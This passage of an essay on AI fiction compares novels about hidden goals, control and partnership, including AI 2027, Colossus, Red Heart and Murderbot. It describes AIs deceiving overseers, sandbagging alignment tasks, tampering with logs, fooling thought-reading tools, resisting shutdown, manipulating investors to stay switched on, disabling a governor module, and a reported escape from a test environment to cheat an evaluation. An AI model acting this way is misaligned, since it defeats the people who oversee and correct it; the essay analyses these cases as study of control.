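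Face tells readers what she is doing, so they don't have to wait for a slip. Of all the methods, this one best shows how hidden goals work step by step, because on one page a reader can see a kind remark, the reason for it, and the other remarks Face considered. The scientists would need this view to be safe, but they don't have it. HAL's chapter works the same way for a few pages, and Clarke placed it after the first murder.

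It also raises doubt about whether Face is a reliable narrator. She wants every human being to adore her, including her readers. Admitting to her scheming makes her rather charming, so she may well have chosen to tell the story this way whether or not it was complete.

### A memo, a vote and two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story with almost no characters. It is an April 2025 forecast written as a story, with footnotes on computing power and research speed. An invented American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese company, DeepCent, which has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies that think about fifty times as fast as people do.

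A document called the Spec sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave. But most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part is about honesty, and it can't distinguish honest claims from ones that merely look honest unless someone can check the answer. Agent-4 therefore ends up with the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the Spec roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

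Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. As long as it seems loyal, OpenBrain will trust it with more work, including the design of Agent-5. Agent-4 secretly intends to make Agent-5 loyal to it and not to the Spec.

OpenBrain discovers some of this through tests. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse if it is doing its best, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 may have been doing badly on purpose and that the noise disrupted the sabotage more than the work. Researchers also use probes, a little like an EEG, that pick up what the model is thinking about. They show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

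Each result could be a fluke, but the safety team writes a memo arguing that together they show Agent-4 is working against the company. Someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. After the public outcry, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Those in favour argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Those against argue that the whole project now depends on a system that may be disloyal. The committee votes 6–4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write an ending for each possible decision.

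In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 is being more careful. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives the company a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool is accurate on every test case, but it falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two machines, and they set up a joint successor to enforce it. People get cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and they grow more trusting with each week that passes without treachery. In mid-2030 the successor uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

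If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message one another in English, which people and weaker models can read. The researchers then take frozen copies from earlier weeks, keep them apart, and ask them all the same questions about their research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand the inside of an AI's mind, and hid this so that it could use the discovery to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

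The replacement, Safer-1, has to think in plain English. It still has bad goals, but it can't plot for long without someone noticing. Like readers of *Crystal Society*, OpenBrain's researchers can read the machine's thoughts, and they use what they learn to design better training. The next model really is aligned. The story ends rather well for most people, although a small committee controls the machines, and by the time a superintelligence called Safer-4 arrives, AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe. The researchers know that if they've made a mistake, they won't be able to find out until it is too late.

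Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful path. Both endings depend on the discovery in September, because without the noise test and the probes there would be no memo and therefore no vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce the discovery with the sentence "It gets caught," but in a footnote they call it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught."

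### When the deceiver doesn't slip

Nearly every machine in these stories slips or confesses. HAL clears his throat and reports a fault that isn't there. Ummon explains the Core's plans, Winston leaves a pun and then admits everything, and Agent-4 does too well on a noisy test. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's new model confesses that it has no loyalty to China, though only to Safer-4, because it wants to make a deal. This pattern exists partly because a novelist can hardly write a story about a hidden goal that never comes to light, so readers meet only the deceivers that are exposed.

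Readers may come to expect a warning and be wrongly reassured when there is none. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, and a loyal machine always passes a certain test. If a disloyal machine is as clumsy as HAL and passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance that the machine is disloyal from 50 per cent to about 9. If a disloyal machine passes 99 times in a hundred, a pass lowers that chance only to about 49.7 per cent, so the characters learn almost nothing from seeing the same result.

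The convention still has some merit. Deception takes effort, and a machine has to become good at it before it can be perfect, so early deceivers may well make mistakes. Researchers have already caught real systems deceiving people in tests. Agent-4 is brilliant at AI research, but it might not be equally good at keeping the stories of thousands of separate copies consistent. Its slips are also more believable than an obvious sign of guilt, because people have to look for them. The researchers find contradictions by separating the copies and comparing their answers, which would be sensible even if Agent-4 had never seemed suspicious.

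Looking harder might not settle the matter, however, because investigators can trust a log only if they trust everyone who could have edited it. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario written with help from the group behind *AI 2027*, Agent-4 tampers with its own records before investigators read them, and the human scientists find the test results ambiguous. Floyd had the same difficulty with HAL, though it was Chandra who had wiped HAL's memory.

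The race ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, comes closest to portraying a machine that no longer gives away its deception. It can do this only because the narrator knows more than anyone in the story. The narrator says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, while the people living through it see a booming economy, friendlier politics and wonderful new apps on their phones.

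## The case for control

The people in the race ending can't see that anything is wrong, so paying closer attention wouldn't save them. They need the power to stop a machine that looks perfectly friendly. The best argument the novels make for control is that nobody can verify a powerful machine's goals, and people who trust the wrong machine may never get the chance to undo the mistake. They should therefore keep the power to correct a machine even when it seems to deserve their trust.

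Some made-up numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a machine with good goals is worth 100 if it runs freely and only 90 if it is supervised, because supervision slows it down. A machine with bad goals does damage worth 200 if people can still stop it and 10,000 if they can't. With a 5 per cent chance of bad goals, the supervised machine is worth 75.5 on average (95 per cent of 90, minus 5 per cent of 200), and the free one is worth minus 405. Setting the machine free is better on average only if the chance of bad goals is below about one in a thousand. Few characters in the stories about concealed goals have good enough evidence to be that sure.

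The calculation assumes that the off switch works, that having one doesn't make the machine more hostile, and that the person in charge of the switch means well. The novels about control give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

### A computer without an off switch

In Jones's *Colossus*, the computer that controls the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America sits inside the Rocky Mountains and has no off switch. The government left one out because an enemy agent or a panicking president could use it, and it expects the world to be safer with a calm, logical machine that nobody can attack or overrule. Charles Forbin, who led the project, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the responsibility.

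Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, called Guardian, and asks to talk to it. Forbin agrees, since this seems to be part of defending the country. The two computers begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories that no human knows, too fast for anyone to follow. The President and the Soviet leader worry about their military secrets and cut the link.

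The computers demand their link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is working again. The leaders give in and the computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, Kupri, then plan to disable the warheads a few at a time during routine maintenance. Because Colossus watches him through cameras and microphones, Forbin pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, and passes messages through her. The humans are now the ones concealing their goals, and they do it poorly. The computers have Kupri killed. Colossus notices the sabotage, sets off one of the altered warheads in its silo, and has a Soviet missile destroy Los Angeles.

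A machine that is harmless only as long as nobody refuses it anything is already in charge, and the leaders discovered this when they cut the link. Colossus had killed nobody until then, so one could argue that they provoked it, but their real mistake came earlier, when they built defences to keep out an enemy and didn't consider that the same defences would keep them out too. Colossus, which claims to rule for humanity's good, tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is "Never?", which suggests that people may eventually stop wanting control back.

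### Testing the switch in advance

Before giving Colossus any missiles, Forbin's government could have tested whether it was able to stop the machine. James P. Hogan, a former engineer who had worked for the computer maker DEC, wrote a novel about such a test, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979).

The novel begins with a case of value misalignment. A survey team on the Moon asks the computer network to remove a ridge, expecting it to send digging equipment. Instead, the network bombards the ridge using a launcher built to throw lunar material into space, and nearly kills the team. It fulfills the request quickly, but has no concept that people would object to the bombardment.

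A more intelligent network that could learn common sense might not make this mistake, but it might also stop people from switching it off. That would be a disaster because the network runs much of life on Earth. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, proposes an experiment. His team will install a learning system on a space station called Janus, cut off from the network on Earth. They will give it a drive to survive and then attack it. If they can still shut it down while it is doing its best to stay on, people on Earth should be able to shut down a similar network. The team names the system Spartacus, after the leader of a slave revolt, and some critics read every story of this kind as the story of a slave revolt.

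The scientists first cut power to parts of Spartacus, but it finds other ways to get power. They attack again, and it learns to guard its supply, then to use its repair drones as fighters and to build better ones. It learns more from each attack about what the humans can do. People die, and before long the team and the soldiers with them are fighting for their lives, unable to shut Spartacus down.

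Spartacus ends the fight itself. It works out that the creatures attacking it, like itself, have minds and want to survive, and it makes peace with them. The ending is happy, but control failed. Dyer wanted to know whether people could switch the machine off, and they couldn't. They survive because Spartacus changed its mind about them, which they had done nothing to ensure.

The experiment also has an obvious flaw, because Dyer's team gave Spartacus its drive to survive and then taught it that humans were dangerous. It might never have fought anyone if they had left it alone. But in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Harms argues that a drive for self-preservation can arise without anyone adding it, because training an AI to solve many problems also pulls it towards staying switched on and gathering resources. So the drive that Dyer's team added might have appeared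 anyway.

Still, restraint can backfire. If restraining the machine in the earlier calculation doubles the chance of bad goals to 10 per cent, and the off switch fails half the time, the supervised machine is worth minus 429 on average, slightly less than the free one. A switch that antagonises the machine is still worth having if it is reliable, but people might be better off without it if it often fails. Dyer's team was at least on a space station when it learned how unreliable its methods were, so failure endangered far fewer people than it would have on Earth.

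### The Turing police

In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an agency called the Turing Registry monitors all AIs without trying to find out which are friendly. If one starts making itself smarter, the agency's police wipe it. The recorded mind of a dead hacker explains that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead".

Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but a family company, Tessier-Ashpool, owns its hardware and its original software. Wintermute wants to merge with the company's second AI, Neuromancer. Together they would be far more intelligent than the law allows. To free them, someone has to speak a password at a terminal in the family's home, and Wintermute is built so that it can't know the word.

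Wintermute therefore has to work through people. It builds a new personality for a shattered war veteran, who then hires a hacker called Case. Surgeons restore Case's lost ability to enter cyberspace, but they also plant sacs of poison in his blood vessels. The sacs will dissolve and cripple him again unless he finishes the job. The law controls Wintermute in much the same way. When three Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them with machines from the resort where they are staying.

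3Jane, an heiress of the family, says the password after Case admits to her that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but argues that it will at least change something. A lock that no AI could open was a clever idea, but it depended on every human who could open it preferring things as they were.

*Neuromancer* is good evidence for the objection that restraint creates hostility. Wintermute commits murder to get past the law. Once it has merged with its other half, it shows no wish to rule or harm humanity and is more interested in finding others of its own kind. The law may have caused several deaths to prevent something fairly harmless. But neither the Turing agents nor Case could have known this. Marie-France Tessier, one of the company's founders, had the wish to merge built into Wintermute, so the law didn't create it. Without the law, Wintermute would have had no reason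 to kill the agents, but people would still have had to take its good intentions on trust, and its treatment of Case and the veteran gave them little cause to do so.

### What Yunna does when her principal is wrong

Colossus, Spartacus and Wintermute all resist when people try to restrain them. In *Red Heart*, Harms imagines an AI that doesn't want to resist. In Shapira, Harms and Gillen's *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a podcast recorded just after the novel came out, he explains that the Chinese government in his alternate history decides in 2018 that human-level AI is a military technology. It builds a secret laboratory, where the hero, Chen Bai, spies for the CIA.

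The AI, Yunna, has corrigibility as her only goal. She serves a "principal", Harms's word for the person or group an AI is supposed to answer to. According to *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, an online review, she wants her principal to know and understand her and is willing to let him change her however he likes. In one scene, Bai says something embarrassing to her and asks her not to tell her principal. She replies that she will report both the remark and his attempt to keep it secret.

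Yunna's candour with her principal is reassuring in a way, because it makes it hard for her to have a concealed goal. HAL had to keep a secret and ended up killing his crew. But her candour also means that anyone who confides in her is confiding in her principal. He can learn a good deal about his staff just by letting them make friends with her, without the cameras and microphones Colossus needed to monitor Forbin.

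Corrigibility requires more than obedience. In an example that could almost come from the novel, Harms told 80,000 Hours about a principal who orders his AI to shut down so that he can modify it. He doesn't know that a spy is in the server room, waiting to tamper with the AI once it is off. A merely obedient AI would shut down without mentioning the spy because nobody asked, while a corrigible AI would warn him before shutting down.

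It doesn't refuse or stall until he has dealt with the spy, even if it is quite sure he is making a mistake. It doesn't exaggerate the danger to change his mind either, since manipulating him would take the decision away from him. This can look perverse when the AI is right, but the rule also has to cover cases in which the AI is confident and wrong, and the AI may be unable to tell the difference. Prime Intellect had no doubt about the First Law when it shut down the alien worlds. A corrigible computer would have told Lawrence why it thought the aliens were a threat, then left them alone when he said no.

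Harms says that much of the book came from noticing a connection between corrigibility and Confucianism. Confucian writers admired the minister who tells his ruler frankly that he is wrong, and Yunna is somewhat like that minister. But according to the *Analects*, a great minister resigns if he can't serve his ruler in the right way, while Yunna can't resign even when the ruler won't listen.

The reviewer found it hard to believe that anybody could build a corrigible AI like her, because nobody knows how to instil any specific value in an AI, and corrigibility seems no easier than the rest. Harms hopes that getting close would be enough. He imagines an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and 1 per cent interested in paperclips. It could escape and make paperclips, but it mostly cares about letting people correct it, so it might help them find the flaw instead. When his interviewer asked how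 one knows which motive wins, Harms said that one doesn't, and called the whole project extremely dangerous.

He has also become less confident that further correction can make a nearly corrigible AI fully corrigible. He used to picture such an AI as a ball rolling into a basin, with each correction bringing it a little nearer to the bottom. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he says that Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, persuaded him that this is probably a bad metaphor. A bit more training may change an AI's behaviour a great deal, and nobody can guarantee that the change will be in the right direction.

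Bai himself is another reason to worry. He knows what his employers want to see, and he shows it to them every day while he works for somebody else. Harms says some readers noticed the parallel between hunting for spies and checking whether an AI is only pretending to be aligned. Harms would not trust an AI's own account of its corrigibility, so he would train it in situations where a human really does try to modify it, and base the reward on what it does. That is sensible, but a deceptive AI could behave well in those situations too, just as a good spy does when someone searches his room.

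A commenter on *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* guesses that Yunna's makers are about 80 per cent confident at the end that they have succeeded, and adds that readers can't infer from this how confident they should be themselves. By the earlier calculation, even a 1 per cent chance of bad goals would be far too high to justify giving up control. Yunna's makers would say they aren't giving it up, but if she is only pretending to be corrigible, they have no more control over her than Forbin had over Colossus.

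### Who commands the machine

If Yunna is instead exactly what she seems, her principal has an extremely capable servant that will carry out even terrible orders after warning him about them. Harms accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that he is advocating an AI that leaves moral judgements to humans, and that bad things will result if bad people command it.

His answer to part of the problem is that the principal doesn't have to be whoever is typing. If a company is the principal and a customer asks for help with a biological weapon, the AI will refuse, because helping would go against the people it really serves. This protects the public from customers, but if the company's leaders wanted the weapon, the AI could only advise them against it.

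The leaders of the project in *Red Heart* aren't all trustworthy either. According to Srdjan's Goodreads review, the project's director stalls the Communist Party while he quietly tries to make Yunna loyal to himself. Corrigibility wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an AI that lets its principal change anything about it might also let him change whom it will serve next, and the Party would have to notice in time to stop him. The principal could be a committee or even all of humanity, but then the AI would need a way to decide what to do when its principals disagree. Bayesian Investor found the novel frustratingly brief on this point and complained that it implies, without much justification, that humanity may have to give up on letting many people influence the leading AI.

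The danger is plainer in Stanfill's *Carbon Zero*, set around Boston about ten years from now. The Townhall columnist calls it "the good news" that Xerxes, the AI roaming the world's servers, stays under its creator's control. This is odd, since the book's main villain is the head of the AI company. The electricity grid, constitutional protections, and military discipline all break down.

Most of the safeguards in the older novels wouldn't help here. An off switch doesn't protect the public if the villain controls it. Xerxes might do well in an experiment like Dyer's, since it would presumably shut down when its creator told it to. Perfect corrigibility would make things worse, because the villain could remove any scruples Xerxes had.

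The column likens the novel to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find secret information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The escapes are similar, but nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Better control over the models would have prevented the break-in, whereas in *Carbon Zero* it would give Xerxes's creator more of what he wants.

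Harms thinks people have to solve both problems, and his interviewer agreed that somebody would need to design institutions to stop a small group from using a corrigible AI to seize power. This follows from the argument for control. If people should stay able to correct a machine because its mistakes may be permanent, they also need to be able to correct whoever commands it, since a ruler with enough obedient machines may be just as hard to remove as Colossus.

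Human rulers have usually depended on other people, who could refuse. The Townhall column compares the America of *Carbon Zero* with the late Roman Republic and mentions the general Sulla, who marched on Rome in 88 BC. His soldiers followed him, but the historian Appian records that all but one of his senior officers refused to lead an army against their own country. Corrigible officers would have objected strongly to Sulla's plan but still carried it out.

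## The case for partnership

The case for partnership begins with the idea that, if machines are going to be powerful, people may be safer with machines that can refuse a tyrant. Sulla's senior officers could refuse him because they had their own idea of what a Roman army was for. But a machine that can refuse orders can also stop an honest engineer from repairing it, so people need some reason to trust its judgement.

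Novelists have come up with three reasons a machine might choose partnership with people. It may love the people who raised it, it may want something it can get only by working with people, or it may have no grievance against people who treat it as a person.

### Raising Jax

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested teaching a machine English the way people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) describes in detail what this might involve. Its AIs, called digients, live in an online world and look like baby animals or small robots. A company called Blue Gamma sells them as talking pets.

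A new digient needs a few months of simulated time to learn to see and move its limbs, but Blue Gamma runs this stage fast enough to finish it in a week. The next stage has to run in real time, because digients learn to talk and get along with others by spending time with people. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, teaches a copper robot named Jax his shapes and gives him a food pellet when he gets them right.

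Jax is good company partly because he is raised with affection, but also because Blue Gamma selects digients for being easy to love before customers start raising them. During development, Ana flags any digients that seem resentful, and the company excludes their genomes from the next generation. When one of them picks up a swear word just before the launch, the company rolls them all back three days, and they lose the memory of the first time they rolled down a hill.

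A hundred thousand people buy digients in the first year. But the company folds, the online world closes, and only about twenty owners of Jax's kind are left to pay programmers to move their digients to a newer world. If the move cost, say, two million dollars, four hundred thousand customers could have paid for it with five dollars each, but twenty owners would need a hundred thousand dollars each. In *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, Chiang told Yeh that Apple had released ten versions of the iPhone in his cat's lifetime. A mind that takes decades to grow up will outlive many computers, and each time one is replaced, someone has to want to keep the mind going. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, thought commerce mattered so much to the plot that "Products" could have replaced "Objects" in the title.

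Ana tries to raise the money from Exponential, a company that wants to build superhuman AI. Its representatives like Jax but turn her down when they learn that he hopes to become a legal person. One of them explains that they are looking for "superintelligent products", and she is offering employees. Ana thinks they want something impossible. The years she spent with Jax gave him the judgement that would make him useful, but also made him someone people owe respect. She believes there is no shortcut to common sense that takes twenty years to acquire.

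This is a strong argument for upbringing. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence tries to type at a console what his machine needs to know about leaving people alone. Jax learns such things by living with someone who minds when he gets them wrong, so nobody has to put them into exact words. If Ana is right, a machine clever enough to be dangerous will also have had a long childhood in which it could grow fond of people.

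Real AI suggests that Ana isn't entirely right. Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, notes that machine learning gives a model only the ability to learn, in the hope that its intelligence will develop much as a child's does. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense from a few months of training on text. Ana could reply that the text contains the experience of millions of people, which took years to gain. But those people weren't bringing up a machine, and the model has no particular reason to be fond of them. If a model can acquire judgement without a childhood, a company can build one that has judgement but lacks the affection that was supposed to make it safe.

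In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the first of the artificial creatures called digients to finally make money is Andro, a personal assistant whose trainer spent years raising a version that would work for anyone. A company called Polytope wants to repeat that success and requires its trainers to wear a drug patch that makes them feel affection for their digients. Ana considers taking a job there to help Jax, the digient she has raised.

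Her friend Derek has a different problem, which is that his digient Marco has grown up enough to argue with him. Marco says he wouldn't edit his own "reward map", the part of him that determines what he enjoys, because he might make a mistake that stopped him from fixing it. Lawrence overlooked this risk. But Marco would let a company that makes sex dolls edit the map. He points out that Blue Gamma designed him to like everything he likes now. He also tells Derek that being ready to make his own decisions can't just mean agreeing with Derek.

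Derek has no good answer. Any parent eventually has to decide whether a child's disagreement is a sign of maturity or a mistake, and with Marco there isn't even a legal age to go by. Derek signs the contract, partly because the money will spare Ana from the patch, and she is horrified. A human who can always overrule the machine isn't its partner, but giving up that power requires the upbringing to have already worked, and Derek has no way to test whether it has.

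Jax never severely tests Ana's trust either, because he has so little power. He damages a sculpture, and later he cracks a wall tile while turning a cartwheel in a robot body. Chiang doesn't recommend child-rearing as a solution. He told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that parents teach children to treat others as they would like to be treated, which requires a child to imagine someone else's feelings. He said nobody knows how to build a machine that can do this. The teaching doesn't always work on people either, and he gave the example of ExxonMobil's executives, who he said almost certainly learned the rule at some point.

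### Mike's friends and HARLIE's investors

In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the Lunar Authority, which runs the Moon as a penal colony, keeps adding hardware to its computer, Mike, until he becomes conscious. Only Mannie, the technician who repairs him, notices. Mike is lonely and has been playing pranks with the payroll, so Mannie goes through lists of jokes with him and marks the funny ones.

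The friendship turns into a conspiracy because each side has something the other wants. The colonists need to stop shipping so much grain to Earth, since Mike calculates that they will otherwise be rioting over food in about seven years. Mike wants company, and the revolution gives it to him. He works out the odds of success, runs the conspirators' telephones, and invents a human leader, Adam Selene, whose voice and face he supplies.

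Such an arrangement only requires that Mike would lose more than he would gain by betraying his friends. It doesn't depend on his being good or on anyone being able to inspect his mind. People deal with strangers on this basis every day, and it could work even with a machine that has no feelings, as long as it has goals that people can help it reach.

But the Authority's Warden thinks he has a useful computer too. Mike keeps the Warden's accounts and handles his calls while helping to overthrow him. He hides his goal as well as Winston does in *Origin*. Readers don't hold this against him because the Warden deserves it and Mannie knows the secret.

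Reactor's *Three Books Where AI Doesn't Take Over the World* (2020) includes Heinlein's novel and calls Mike "instantly lovable". This is a generous reading of a book in which a computer secretly leads a revolution and, as Adam Selene, becomes the public face of the new government. Mike cooperates with Mannie and two other main conspirators, the only people who know who Selene really is, but deceives about three million others.

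Heinlein also avoids the hardest part of a bargain, when the two sides stop wanting the same thing. Earth's forces bomb the Moon near the end of the war, and Mike never speaks again. Mannie doesn't know whether Mike is dead. So the colonists never learn what Mike would have done if their new government had bored him, or if they had decided that a computer shouldn't lead a free people.

In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), the machine has a more urgent reason to cooperate. HARLIE is an experimental AI with the temperament of a clever adolescent. David Auberson, the psychologist responsible for guiding him to maturity, has long conversations with him about love and what human beings are for. The company that owns HARLIE is losing money on him, and one of its directors wants to switch him off.

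HARLIE therefore sets out to make himself useful. He designs the Graphic Omniscient Device, or G.O.D., a vast computer meant to answer questions no human can. Auberson wants to save HARLIE, HARLIE wants to live, and the directors want a product, so everyone seems to gain. The directors approve the plan, which achieves HARLIE's purpose of staying switched on. Auberson discovers only afterward that HARLIE has kept quiet about how little use the machine will be to the people paying for it.

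Until that point, an honest HARLIE would have behaved almost identically. One way to tell cooperation from manipulation is to ask whether the plan would survive if everyone involved knew what the machine knew. Mannie would probably still have joined the revolution, since he knew nearly everything about it, but the directors would surely have voted no. People can apply this test only after they learn what the machine was hiding, which in HARLIE's case is after he has his money.

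HARLIE isn't malicious, and the directors did threaten to kill him. One could blame them for making his survival depend on a sales pitch. The argument for rights starts from the idea that he would have had much less reason to mislead anyone if he had been sure they wouldn't shut him down.

### The module in Murderbot's head

The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a security guard, built from machinery and cloned human tissue, that a company rents to customers. A governor module in its head is meant to punish disobedience with pain, but the guard secretly disabled the module about four years before the story begins. Although it privately calls itself Murderbot, it has spent its freedom mostly doing its job and watching television serials.

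Murderbot's current clients are a group of scientists on an unexplored planet. They find out that nothing has been forcing it to protect them, and at least one of them is alarmed. But for years it could have killed its clients, and it has repeatedly risked its life to save these scientists. Its good behaviour is better evidence that it can be trusted than HAL's good behaviour on probation, because Murderbot could have walked away.

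The module wouldn't have kept the scientists safe in any case. Their enemies seize control of another group's guards and make them kill the people they were supposed to protect. When the attackers plant a similar device in Murderbot, it shoots itself so that it can't hurt its clients. In *Artificial Condition* (2018), Murderbot investigates an earlier massacre it took part in and learns that malicious code caused the killings. It had disabled its module so that no one could make it do such a thing again. Anyone who gained control of these guards could command them to do terrible things, as the villain of *Carbon Zero* could with his machine.

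Wells thus makes a stronger case for rights than the usual argument that kindness prevents revolt. A machine that is free to refuse orders can refuse them from someone who steals the controls. Her argument doesn't depend on the machine's affection for people either. Murderbot dislikes eye contact and would rather watch its serials than talk to the people it guards. At the end of the first book, the scientists' leader, Dr Mensah, buys it and offers it a home on her planet, where it would have legal protection and a human guardian. It slips away on a cargo ship because it doesn't want anyone, however kind, to decide what it wants.

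Murderbot is about as powerful as a well-armed soldier, though, so a mistake about its character would have led to a handful of deaths. Trusting a superintelligence on the same evidence would be a much bigger gamble. The four years of good behavior would also be weaker evidence if the machine were waiting for a chance to do harm. Murderbot wasn't, but Agent-4 in *AI 2027* was, and it also had a good record.

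A machine also needs to be the kind of thing that can have rights. Chiang told Crockett that respecting colleagues means weighing their preferences against one's own. A woodworker who looks after a chisel serves only himself, he said, because the chisel doesn't want to be sharp. He thinks no current AI system has preferences and none will in the foreseeable future. According to Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, he went further in an essay for *The Atlantic*, arguing that the assistant a user talks to is as fictional as a Julius Caesar whose lines the same program wrote.

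If he is right, nobody wrongs a chatbot by switching it off, but the chatbot could still be dangerous. A machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as VIXAL-4 probably does when it makes money.

### What the word "control" carries with it

Kanta Dihal thinks that people have long confused these questions. Her chapter *Enslaved Minds* starts from the dream of a life of ease, which some people have achieved by making others do the work. Machines could take over physical labour without raising much of an ethical problem, but a machine with a mind might be justified in rebelling, just as human slaves have been. Dihal compares fictional robot uprisings with the long history of slave revolts and concludes that the stories offer a new way to think about the subjection of human beings.

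One of her examples, Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy (2014–2016), is less familiar than *R.U.R.* The goddess Athena founds a city on the plan of Plato's *Republic* and brings in robots to do the heavy work, so that nobody needs slaves. Sokrates questions the robots, as he does everyone, and one of them answers by planting bulbs that spell out a word when they flower. The citizens then have to face the possibility that they have been keeping slaves. The robot later becomes a citizen and a philosopher, so Walton portrays the same injustice as Čapek without the massacre.

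Other contributors to *AI Narratives* found the same pattern in much older stories. Henrickson quotes Kevin LaGrandeur's conclusion that people who build super-powerful servants to extend their own power put that power at risk. She also reports that Gabriel Recchia, who studied the language of films and television, found that the word "control" is prominent when characters talk about AI and often expresses a fear that either the humans or the machine will lose control.

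If Dihal is right, the word carries some of the history of slavery. A slave owner's control meant he could make people work and keep what they produced. An engineer who talks about controlling an AI may only mean that she can stop it if it goes wrong. The governor module does both, since it would stop a guard from shooting a customer and also makes the guard work for nothing. People could keep the power to stop a machine and give up the power to exploit it, much as a state can arrest its citizens without owning them. Switching a machine off would then need the kind of justification an arrest does, and owning the machine wouldn't be enough.

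Dihal's history explains why audiences so easily imagine a robot as a rebel, and it should make them suspicious when a character says that robots are happy to serve. It is less helpful in deciding whether a particular machine is dangerous. The pancake robot needs to be repaired rather than freed, and the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" are more like slave owners than slaves.

### Webmind and the colonel

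Robert J. Sawyer's trilogy *Wake* (2009), *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011) puts the two camps into conflict. A mind emerges by accident from stray data on the World Wide Web. Caitlin Decter, a blind teenager who is good at mathematics, discovers it when an implant meant to give her sight also lets her see the structure of the web. She teaches it to read and befriends it, and it takes the name Webmind. WATCH, an American security agency, also discovers Webmind and decides to destroy it.

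Colonel Peyton Hume, an AI expert who advises the agency, argues for destroying Webmind. He argues that it is growing more capable and that nobody designed it or knows what it wants. It may be friendly now, but people can be sure of stopping it only while it is still weak. If they wait until it does something terrible, they will probably be too late. Hume, who is neither stupid nor cruel, is making the case for control when time is short.

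Caitlin argues that Webmind has no reason to treat humanity as a rival. It doesn't need food or land, and people supply the conversation and surprises that make its existence interesting, so both sides can gain. She has also seen it learn. When it watches through a webcam as a girl kills herself, it does nothing because it doesn't know that it should. Caitlin is appalled and explains why it should have helped, and afterwards it does try to help people. To Caitlin, this shows that it can become good, though Hume could fairly object that it learned this lesson only after the girl had died.

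Neither argument settles the matter. The agency's first attack fails, and Webmind then announces itself to the world and gets rid of nearly all spam email, which makes it popular. It goes on to help with medical research and international disputes. Hume keeps trying to destroy it, but it now has millions of friends. Readers know that Webmind means well because it narrates part of the story, but Hume can judge it only by its favours, which a hostile machine could also do.

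In *Wonder*, Webmind recruits hackers, brings down the government of China and replaces it with a democracy. Sawyer treats this as a happy outcome, and the government in the novel has done some dreadful things. But nobody could have stopped Webmind if it had chosen a worse government for more than a billion people. Although Hume was wrong about Webmind's intentions, he was right about its power, and an AI with that much power stays in a partnership only because it wants to.

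### Who made them good?

Heinlein's Mike wakes up friendly, and Webmind more or less does too. Heinlein explains roughly how much hardware Mike needed to become conscious, but not why that hardware should produce a sense of humour and loyalty. Mike has these traits because Heinlein gave them to him, just as Banks made the Minds of the Culture good-natured. The success of a fictional partnership therefore doesn't show that anyone could have one in reality.

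The same objection applies to fictional villains. Jones decided that Colossus would destroy Los Angeles, and Kokotajlo and colleagues decided what Agent-4 would secretly want. A reader who dismisses Mike as wishful thinking can't then treat Colossus as evidence, because neither character shows how likely a real machine is to be friendly or hostile.

The novels are more useful on problems that don't depend on the machine's character. An obedient guard will obey anyone who captures its controls, however good or bad it is. HARLIE's directors couldn't tell help from a swindle, and they couldn't have done so even if he had been completely honest. Ana would have had the same difficulties with money and obsolete software if Jax had been badly behaved.

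Still, imagined villains and imagined friends don't count equally when people have to decide what to do. The mere possibility of a hostile machine justifies some caution, but people can't safely give up their means of stopping a machine unless it is very likely to be friendly. This favours control, unless control turns machines hostile that would otherwise have been friendly. HARLIE's story suggests that it might, but Gerrold invented that outcome too.

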